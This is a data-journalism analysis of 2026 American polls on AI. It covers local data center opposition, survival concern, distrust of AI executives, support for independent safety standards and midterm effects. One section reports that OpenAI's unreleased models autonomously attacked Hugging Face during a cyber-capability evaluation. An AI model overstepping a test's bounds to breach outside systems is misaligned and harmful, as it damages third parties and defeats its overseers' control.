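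CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, from June, reports that few people said they knew a lot about data centers. Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify how large the data center would be, where its electricity would come from or what it would pay in local taxes, so people had to imagine these details.

### Is it only "not in my backyard"?

The ABC poll suggests that only a small part of the opposition to data centers comes from people who would accept them elsewhere but not nearby, as people often do with prisons or landfills. About two-thirds of adults opposed building new ones anywhere in the country. Opposition to building them in respondents' own communities was higher, but with so many already opposed nationally, it had limited room to rise.

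Opposition to local data centers reflects more than a dislike of AI. In September, 72% opposed a local data center, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. So at least 19% of adults opposed the data center without expecting more harm than good from AI. The same calculation for March gives at least 10%. Opposition to data centers grew over those six months while expectations for daily life stayed about the same, which suggests local causes such as electricity prices and disputes over building plans.

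In March, Gen Z was about as pessimistic as other generations about AI in daily life, but 74% of Gen Z opposed a local data center, compared with 59% of baby boomers. Among income groups, people with household incomes over $200,000 were the least opposed, at 56%.

Republicans are less hostile to data centers than Democrats, but in the UMass survey they still opposed one in their community by 52% to 18%. Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were opposed, by 42% to 25%. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that views of data centers became more negative and more polarized by party in the first half of 2026.

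### Electricity, water and what might change minds

In March, Quinnipiac read opponents of a nearby data center a list of three possible reasons and let them choose as many as they liked. Of these opponents, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. That 72% is a share of opponents, unlike the 72% of all adults who opposed a data center in September. Opponents who chose electricity costs made up about 47% of all adults in March.

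Among the 24% of adults who supported a data center, 77% cited job creation as a reason, 53% cited increased tax revenue and 47% cited the potential for creating a tech hub. Supporters who cited jobs therefore made up about 18% of all adults.

Both lists were incomplete. Opponents in the UMass survey also mentioned land use, local disruption and a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it. Quinnipiac's list didn't include distrust, so it couldn't show how many people objected to the industry rather than the data center itself. Concern about AI's environmental impact appears to be growing. Associated Press' *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026) reports that a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found more concern than a year earlier.

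If people object to data centers mainly because of electricity bills and water, companies could address some of those objections with money. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports an October survey in which support for statewide bans on new data centers softened when companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. But respondents can assume that a promise in a survey question will be kept. Most adults distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a real promise from such a company might persuade fewer people, unless a law or contract forced the company to pay.

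## Human survival, misuse by people, and trust in company leaders

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Most adults (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including the 45% of adults who had none.

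### What "concerned" measures

Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about a threat to human survival, not how likely they thought it was. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on its likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of humanity ending at 1% has good reason to be very concerned, and so does someone who puts it at 60%. Both would count toward the 38%.

People who weren't concerned may also have had different beliefs. Some may think extinction is impossible, some may expect it only centuries from now, and others may see no point in worrying about something they can't control. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people think AI is safe.

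The question's wording also makes it easy to express concern. "Could potentially" means only that something is possible, and "future AI systems" sets no date, so a respondent who answers "not concerned at all" has to dismiss a possibility with no time limit.

The answer format also affects how much concern a poll finds. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick any number. Of these, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Quinnipiac University asked in March how concerned people were about AI in general, and 80% said they were very (38%) or somewhat (42%) concerned. Someone with a mild worry can tick "cautious" on a list and leave "concerned" blank, but on Quinnipiac's scale the same person is "somewhat concerned". A list like YouGov's would probably have produced a figure below 73%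 in September as well.

The 80% in March and the 73% in September are answers to different questions, so they don't show that concern fell.

### Surveys that ask about the size of the risk

Politico commissioned a poll that came closer to asking about likelihood. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

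Both articles say about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The three published shares add up to 63%, and rounding could account for at most another 1.5 points, so "more than six in ten" would be more accurate. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample of that size, so it apparently leaves out the design effect. A design effect like Quinnipiac's would raise the margin to about 2.6 points.

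Politico's answers still aren't probabilities, apart from "almost certain". People use "risk" to mean the chance of a bad outcome, its severity or a mixture of the two. An engineer might call a 2% chance of human extinction a significant risk, while someone else might reserve "significant" for a 40% chance.

The share is much lower when a poll asks directly whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports 27% of 3,008 registered voters.

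| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat; 38% very |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's September 2026 poll | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate; 37% at least significant; 17% almost certain |
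| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How likely it is that advanced AI causes significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards | half say very likely |
| Jain, on a survey of May and June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

If the samples in the first and last rows were comparable, at most 37% of the people concerned about human survival (27 / 73) would also call extinction likely. The comparison is rough because Jain's respondents were registered voters and answered before the summer's security incidents, which may have raised the 27% figure since. But that figure would have to more than double, to about 55%, before three-quarters of the concerned people could also be calling extinction likely.

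The Future of Life Institute result is higher than Jain's because "significant harm" includes outcomes much milder than extinction, such as a wave of fraud or mass unemployment, and because the question was about companies building advanced AI without proper safeguards. A respondent who expects good safeguards could still say that harm would be very likely without them.

News headlines often describe these different measures as "fear". International Business Times used the word in its headline about Quinnipiac's 73%, although almost half of those people were only "somewhat" concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used it for the Politico poll, in which people judged the size of a risk rather than reporting a feeling. A reader who saw both headlines would think two pollsters had measured the same thing and found that fear had risen 10 points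 in under two weeks.

### What people had heard before Quinnipiac called

In mid-July, Hugging Face reported a security incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had caused the breach during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the Associated Press report, published by ABC News, was headlined *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026).

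Berkowitz writes that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" in the week before 12 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one reason to slow down, and warned that a future swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman wrote in support that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

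President Trump replied on Monday, 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes posts in which the president called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a podcast interview that day, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

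Quinnipiac's interviewers started calling ten days later. By then, anyone who followed the news had heard the heads of several AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic, and had heard President Trump deny it. Trump had also made "guardrails" a contested word. Some respondents who called guardrails important may have partly meant to criticize him, and some of his supporters may have avoided the word so as not to criticize him.

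### What one poll can say about the effect of these events

The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal presents the 73% as reflecting the "doomsday worries" that followed the breaches and Amodei's warning. That is plausible, but Quinnipiac had never asked about human survival, misuse or company leaders in this form before, so there is no earlier result to show whether the figure had risen since June.

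Answers about harm in daily life and about the speed of AI development changed little over the summer, but worry about human survival could still have risen. Two surveys had found such worry before July. The Future of Life Institute published its survey in 2025, and Jain's respondents answered in late May and early June.

Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and Trump's posts came on the second of its three days. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Trump had evidently not convinced most of his own voters that the danger was a hoax, but these figures don't show whether his posts persuaded some of them. Public First could compare the answers from 13 September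 with those from 15 September, but people who respond to an online survey on its first day may differ from those who respond on its last.

A pollster can also ask people whether they have heard of the breach and compare how worried the two groups are. But people who already worry about AI probably read more news about it, so a difference between the groups wouldn't by itself show that the breach caused worry. Describing the breach to a random half of the sample would avoid that problem, but it would measure the effect of hearing a description during a survey, when people are paying attention and nobody is contradicting it.

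The most informative method is to interview the same people before and after an event. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that could serve as the first round. The center interviewed members of its panel from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's disclosure, though a few respondents may have seen Hugging Face's own report. If the center asks them the same questions again, it can count how many people changed their answers after July and in which direction. But it would still be hard to separate the effect of the breach from that of the executives' warnings or the president's response, because most people heard about all three within a few months.

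### People using AI, or AI agents

In its release, Quinnipiac describes the 52% who worry more about human misuse as "over half" of Americans. The margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true share could be slightly below half. It is much more certain that misuse is the more common worry, since its 19-point lead is well outside the margin of error.

The 33% includes only people who worry more about agents than about people misusing AI, so the share who worry about agents at all could be higher. Someone who is very worried about both, but slightly more about misuse, counts only toward the 52%. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac professor Brian O'Neill said Americans were "much more worried" about misuse, but the results show only that more people put misuse first, not how much more each person worried about it.

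Twelve percent gave no opinion, a large share for a telephone poll on a subject so prominent in the news. The release lists no "both equally" answer, so some of the 12% may be people who find both equally worrying.

The question about misuse also helps to interpret the question about human survival, which didn't specify how AI might threaten it. Some of the 73% may have imagined AI systems turning against people, and others a terrorist using AI to design a virus. At most 33% of adults were both concerned about survival and more worried about agents. So at least 40% of adults (73 − 33), or at least 55% of those concerned about survival (40 / 73), did not name agents as their greater worry. Most of the people concerned about survival, then, were probably not thinking mainly of AI systems turning against people.

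A year earlier, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked about misuse alone. It asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, and 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The advocacy group Demand Progress published the results.

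Fewer people said yes to Bullfinch's question than were concerned about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll, even though it is easier to believe that somebody will misuse AI than that humanity is in danger. This is probably largely because more people answered "unsure" in Bullfinch's survey. Among people who took a side, 79% said yes in Bullfinch's survey and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's. Bullfinch's examples also mix two dangers. Building a weapon requires a person who wants one, but "blackmailing users" could describe a criminal using a chatbot or an AI system making threats on its own.

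Quinnipiac's two answers don't clearly cover harm caused by a company's carelessness, which is one way to see the breach of Hugging Face. People at OpenAI decided to test how well the models could hack, and the models then attacked Hugging Face on their own. A respondent who blames the models would choose autonomous agents, while one who blames OpenAI for careless testing might choose humans, even though nobody there was using AI "to do harm".

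Safety standards need to account for both dangers because each calls for different precautions. To prevent misuse, a company can make its models refuse dangerous requests and can check who its customers are. Neither precaution would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing it would have required better barriers around the test and closer monitoring of the models. Amodei's essay lists both loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. The 86% who support independent safety standards may want them mostly to address one of these dangers, or to address both. Standards that covered only autonomous agents would miss misuse by people, which more people put first.

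### Trust in company leaders

Only 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had "some", 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none at all. Summaries usually count "some" as trust and "not so much" as distrust, though the two answers are not far apart. The 45% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on how the middle answers are grouped.

Quinnipiac's release doesn't specify what people would be trusting the leaders to do. A person might trust an executive to build a good product but not to tell the truth about its dangers or put safety ahead of profit. The release also gives no comparison with leaders in other industries. If three-quarters of adults also distrust the heads of oil companies or banks, the result may reflect a general suspicion of big business.

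Quinnipiac's respondents also had to decide which leaders they were judging. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports answers to open-ended questions. People's opinions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, depended less on the product than on how they already felt about Musk. A 79-year-old Democrat in Kansas wrote that Anthropic's ethics made her more interested in using its model, Claude. Quinnipiac's question combines such opinions into one answer, so strong dislike of one famous executive could lower the result for all the leaders.

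The leaders also disagreed in September, when Amodei, Altman and Musk warned of serious danger and Huang called the risks overblown. Some people may distrust the leaders for seeming to exaggerate, and others for seeming reckless.

The Politico poll suggests that recklessness is the more common complaint. About half of its respondents thought the AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important. Even if every adult who suspected marketing also distrusted the leaders, they would account for only 26 of the 74 points in Quinnipiac's result. The other 48 points would have to come from people who thought the warnings were sincere or weren't sure. The polls had different samples, so this is only an estimate, but many people evidently distrust the leaders without thinking their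 warnings are marketing. Landymore quotes the researcher who left Anthropic as claiming that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". For someone who accepts that claim, the leaders' sincerity is a reason to distrust them, because they are building the technology anyway.

Tamilla Triantoro, the business professor who commented on the poll, said that Americans were not convinced that AI's advances were in their interests and that the industry needed to give them a reason to welcome it. Useful products might win over people who see no benefit in AI, but they would do less to persuade those who think AI executives are risking other people's lives.

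### Does distrust explain the demand for independent standards?

People may plausibly want outside standards because they distrust the companies, but the overlap between the two opinions isn't evidence of that. Since 74% of adults distrust the leaders and 86% support the standards, at least 60% must do both (74 + 86 − 100), and they make up at least 70% of the standards' supporters. Two opinions this common would overlap heavily even if they were unrelated. Testing for a link requires comparing support among people who distrust the leaders with support among people who trust them, but Quinnipiac's release reports the two questions separately.

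The totals do limit what that comparison could show. Let *d* be support for the standards among the 74% who distrust the leaders and *t* support among the 24% who trust them. If the 2% who gave no answer about trust supported the standards at the average rate, then

0.74 × *d* + 0.24 × *t* = 0.98 × 0.86

If people who distrust the leaders and people who trust them supported the standards equally, both figures would be 86%, and distrust would explain none of the support. If 90% of the distrustful supported the standards, 74% of the trusting would too. If 95% of the distrustful did, 58% of the trusting would. Distrust might then add as much as 28 points to the national result, a large effect, but most people who trust the leaders would still support the standards. Support among the trusting could fall below half only if about 98% or more of the distrustful supported the standards.

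In Verasight's survey, 43% of adults said that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said that they were designed mainly to protect the public. Since 89% of the same sample supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems, at least 46% of adults (89 − 43), or just over half of the supporters, supported it without holding that suspicion. Suspicion of the industry's motives may well increase support for independent review, but many people want it for some other reason.

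One such reason is that people expect outside checks even where they trust the company. Passengers who trust an airline still want inspectors to examine its planes, because honest companies make mistakes. Competition is another reason. Amodei warns in his essay that commercial incentives can lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which a careful company falls behind careless ones. Standards that bind every company would reduce that pressure, so people who believe Amodei means well also have a reason to want them.

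Trust in company leaders could raise support for standards as well as lower it. Berkowitz reports that after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of the most advanced models and letting the government block unsafe ones. People who trust Anthropic may want standards because its leaders recommend them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, by contrast, accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and someone who shares that distrust might oppose safety standards because they see them as a way for large companies to keep out smaller rivals.

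Many people who want outside standards also distrust the government's approach. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told them that the president's approach was to allow "these companies to do whatever they want". Her complaint is about both the companies and the president, who could restrain them, so it's hard to say which concern would lead someone like her to support independent standards.

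Quinnipiac could compare support for the standards among trusting and distrustful respondents without new interviews, since the same 1,202 adults answered both questions. The trusting group would contain about 290 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to tell 58% support from 86%. Even a large gap would not show which opinion came first. Some people may want standards because they distrust the leaders, and others may distrust them because they think the industry has resisted standards. To separate these explanations, a pollster could give a random half of the sample a reason to trust the companies, such as an example of one that delayed a model over safety concerns, then ask everyone about the standards.

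## Whether these opinions decide votes

On 29 September, the day before its AI release, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference and 16% gave no opinion.

People can prefer a candidate's position without voting for the candidate because of it. A lifelong Democratic voter, for example, may like a candidate's strict views on AI but would vote for the Democrat anyway. The 71% can change an election only if some of them care enough about AI to switch sides, or to vote when they would otherwise have stayed home.

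### Registered voters and other adults

Quinnipiac's results on safety standards and human survival cover all adults, but its results on candidates and parties cover only registered voters. In its July statement, the Quinnipiac University Poll called these voters "self-identified", meaning that it takes people's word that they are registered. In a national survey that month by Marquette Law School (2026), 82% of adults said they were registered, but only 54% were absolutely certain to vote in November. Detailed tables from Marquette Law School (2026) show that 48% of registered voters followed politics most of the time, compared with 15% of unregistered adults.

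If 82% of Quinnipiac's September respondents were registered to vote, the voter results come from about 990 people and have a margin of error of about 3.9 points.

The 71% who prefer candidates with strict views is 15 points below the 86% who support independent safety standards. Leaving out unregistered adults can explain only a little of that gap. Even if every one of them supported the standards, support among registered voters would still be

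(86 − 18) / 82 = 83%

So if both results are from the same interviews, at least 12 of the 15 points must come from the difference between the questions. Some voters may want independent standards without caring what a candidate thinks about AI. Others may support standards in principle but not want anything "stricter" than what exists now.

Many Republican voters probably share the preference for candidates who support stricter guardrails. In the same poll, 39% of voters wanted Republicans to win the House of Representatives. If 85% of all other voters preferred such candidates, about half of that 39% must have too.

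### Which party voters trust on AI

The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI is almost the same as their 12-point lead on who should control the House (51% to 39%). Many voters may simply have named the party they already supported. But the Democrats led by 24 points on health care, so voters do sometimes distinguish between a party and its record on an issue. AI also had by far the most voters without an opinion, compared with between 4% and 6% for each of the other six issues in the poll.

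Other pollsters found no such lead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll published two weeks earlier found a small Republican advantage. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll had the Democrats ahead 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. In a December 2025 survey by Navigator Research, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 25% the Republicans. AP-NORC, which interviewed adults in the same week as Quinnipiac, also found the parties about even, with 39% trusting neither.

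The answer options explain part of this. Quinnipiac didn't offer "no difference between the parties" as an option, so voters had to volunteer it, and people who don't think to do so will often name the party they like better. That can't explain the Republican advantage in the Times/Siena poll, though. Some voters may trust whichever party seems more focused on AI. According to Boudreau, 19% of Americans said in September that President Trump and Republicans in Congress were focused on AI, and 13% said so of Democrats in Congress. With polls this far apart, neither party had a secure advantage on AI before the election.

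### Many believers, few single-issue voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when it competes with other issues, such as when they decide how to vote. A very common opinion can still have low salience. Nearly everyone wants clean drinking water, but few people vote on it unless something is wrong with their own water.

In a survey by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, but Jain reports that only 6% of the same voters named AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

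Those figures also show that believing extinction likely had little effect on voters' priorities. Only about 2% of voters (27 − 25) both held that belief and named AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% (4 / 73) of everyone else. Because of rounding, the two groups may not differ at all.

The survey report's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A person can fear extinction from AI and still put the cost of living and health care first because those problems are already here, or because no candidate seems able to do anything about AI. Some may also have answered "likely" without much thought. In any of these cases, a candidate who promises AI safety rules can't count on their votes.

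Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. That could change quickly. Jain compares such a change to what happened in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. Earlier polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans in that year's elections. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters.

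### Signs that AI matters more than it did

Navigator asked people what the president and Congress should prioritize. In September, 16% named AI, up from 7% in December. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a 9-point rise is much larger than chance would usually produce. AI was still far behind inflation and the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (38%).

The Argument's earlier poll found 6% and Navigator's found 16%, but the two polls counted priorities differently, so the gap doesn't show that salience nearly tripled. Navigator evidently let respondents name several priorities, since the shares add up to well over 100%, while The Argument counted only the top two. A middling issue is more likely to appear on a longer list. Navigator's comparison with its own December survey is better evidence of a trend.

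Data centers made AI a local issue. In July, 76% of Pennsylvania voters told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were following news about AI data centers very or somewhat closely. Local opposition was also growing, and candidates had something specific to promise. Voters can see whether a data center gets built nearby, but few can tell whether a member of Congress has made AI models safer.

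Just before the election, people who doubted that voters cared about AI data centers pointed to an NBC News poll in which only 3% called them the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replies that nobody would have named them in 2024. It adds that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centers, so some of the many people who named the cost of living may have had data centers partly in mind. The second point is plausible, but a voter angry about electricity bills may be just as angry about rent and groceries.

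### How wording turns 3% into 57%

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Exit polls included direct questions about data centers, but their results are hard to compare.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects the main voter polls. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate for Congress, including 23% who said crucial. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), found that about one in four called AI data centers crucial.

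Voters in NBC's poll rated each factor separately, so they could call as many of them important as they liked. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five a crucial or major factor, which makes 56% a fairly low score.

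In late October, the survey company TrueDot tested how question wording affected the answers of 1,952 registered voters. It asked a random half how much weight they gave to candidates' positions on data centers when deciding how to vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said they had. With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap.

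OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the survey and had an interest in low numbers. That interest can't explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample. The first version of the question is worded as if data centers had some influence, so people may say they did to be agreeable. The second makes it easy to say no, and some people may do so because they don't like to think a campaign issue influenced them.

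| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Boudreau, September 2026 | What the president and Congress should prioritize, several answers possible | 16% name AI |
| Reason, on NBC's October 2026 poll | The most important issue facing the country | 3% name AI data centers |
| Lundry, on TrueDot's October 2026 survey | The most important issue in their vote, out of 15 | 3% name data centers |
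| Lundry, on the same survey | Whether candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote at all | 33% yes |
| Lundry, on the same survey | How much those positions influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| Lundry, on the AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | Importance of AI data centers to their vote | about 25% crucial |
| Lundry, on NBC's November 2026 exit poll | Importance of AI and data centers to their vote | 56% crucial or major |

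Five of the last six rows cover only data centers or candidates' positions on them, and the sixth, NBC's exit poll, combines AI and data centers. None of the six measures how many people based their vote on AI safety rules. The two subjects seem to overlap little. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI.

### Landslides on local ballots

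Voters sided with restrictions on data centers in almost every local measure. Lundry counts 46 such results out of 47 measures in ten states. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, which counted 40 out of 41. The totals differ because the two lists include different measures.

In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn each of them. Residents clearly cared enough to gather signatures and to vote against the project even when it was probably not going ahead.

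But towns like Wilmington aren't typical. Measures usually get onto the ballot where there is already a project or a group of angry residents, and all 47 together drew only about 260,000 votes. Local measures also don't require voters to choose between data centers and anything else, so a Republican could vote against a data center and for every Republican on the same ballot. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

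The ballot wording also mattered here. Support for restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, but only 51% in five measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centers. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

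Harwood's rule was closer to the proposal that 86% supported in the Quinnipiac poll than a data center ban is, because the rule and the proposal both call for an outside check rather than a prohibition. One small town's vote on industrial projects is very weak evidence about AI companies. But Lundry's comparison suggests that campaigning for independent standards would be harder than campaigning against a particular building, which voters can easily picture.

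### Did data centers elect Democrats?

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won difficult races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. Lundry writes that a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck.

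Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Lundry disagrees in part, arguing that the election was about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

Democrats did well nearly everywhere, which makes the effect of any single issue hard to isolate. Trump's approval rating was 34% in Quinnipiac's late September poll, and Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa. A candidate who attacked data centers and won may have won for the same reasons as candidates who hardly mentioned them.

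Exit polls don't show whether opposition to data centers changed votes. CBS News (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. But Lundry reports that in CBS's national exit poll 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed one, so opponents will include a larger share of Democrats than supporters do, even if nobody changed their vote. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing voters who backed the same candidate in 2024 but disagree about data centers, or by comparing how far the vote moved in counties with a planned data center and in similar counties without one.

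Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so Brown's lead of about five points would have disappeared if 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted. If Ohio resembled the country, about 3% of its voters considered data centers their most important issue. For these voters alone to have decided the race, nearly all of them would have had to be people who would otherwise have chosen Husted, which is very unlikely because Democrats are more opposed to data centers. But if data centers had some influence on a third of Ohio voters, as in the lower of TrueDot's two results, the issue would have decided the race if it moved about one in thirteen of them from Husted to Brown. So data centers could have decided the race, though no survey shows that they did.

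In the Talking Points Memo article, the researchers who run the University of Massachusetts poll argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt them. Their evidence is an August survey that found opposition in both parties, which is consistent with an effect on votes but doesn't measure one. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. The figure comes from a Hart Research exit poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power. It doesn't measure an effect on votes either, because voters can prefer a party on one issue and choose their candidate for another reason.

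Reason notes, however, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and that campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats may also have run these ads in more Republican places, in which case the ads could have helped even though the candidates did worse than average.

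### What AI companies' money achieved

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the election, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

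The money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and uniform national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

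In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. This was the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, but a strong year for Democrats could explain this result too.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That record is weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million the groups spent on the losing side was crypto money against Sherrod Brown. The results seem to reflect voters' views of Republicans more than their views of AI. Conservative AI groups backed losing Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine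 and Kansas. In Colorado and North Carolina, groups that want stricter rules spent against Republican House candidates, and the Democrats won.

The groups' choice of races may be more informative than their number of wins. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest network, Leading the Future, spent mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. But White has described crypto groups similarly giving small amounts to near-certain winners, to earn the candidates' goodwill and improve the groups' own record, so AI's unpopularity may be only part of the reason.

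The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District came closer than any other race to being a vote on AI safety rules. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, which Leading the Future could count as a success. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either candidate, and that opinion, which 71% of voters share, couldn't decide the race.

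## What government and companies did about independent checks

The 86% in Quinnipiac's September poll supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. By early December 2026, no federal law did this. Six large companies had promised to hire outside auditors, two of them had brought outside researchers into their offices, and California had a law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans. How close these measures come to what people supported depends on details that the poll question left open:

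- who writes the standard
- who tests whether a company meets it
- who may publish the results
- who can stop the release of a model that fails
- what happens to a company that doesn't comply

The Federal Aviation Administration sets the safety standard for a new airliner, decides whether the plane meets it, and can keep the plane out of service. No organization in the United States has all of those powers over AI.

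### The White House Accord

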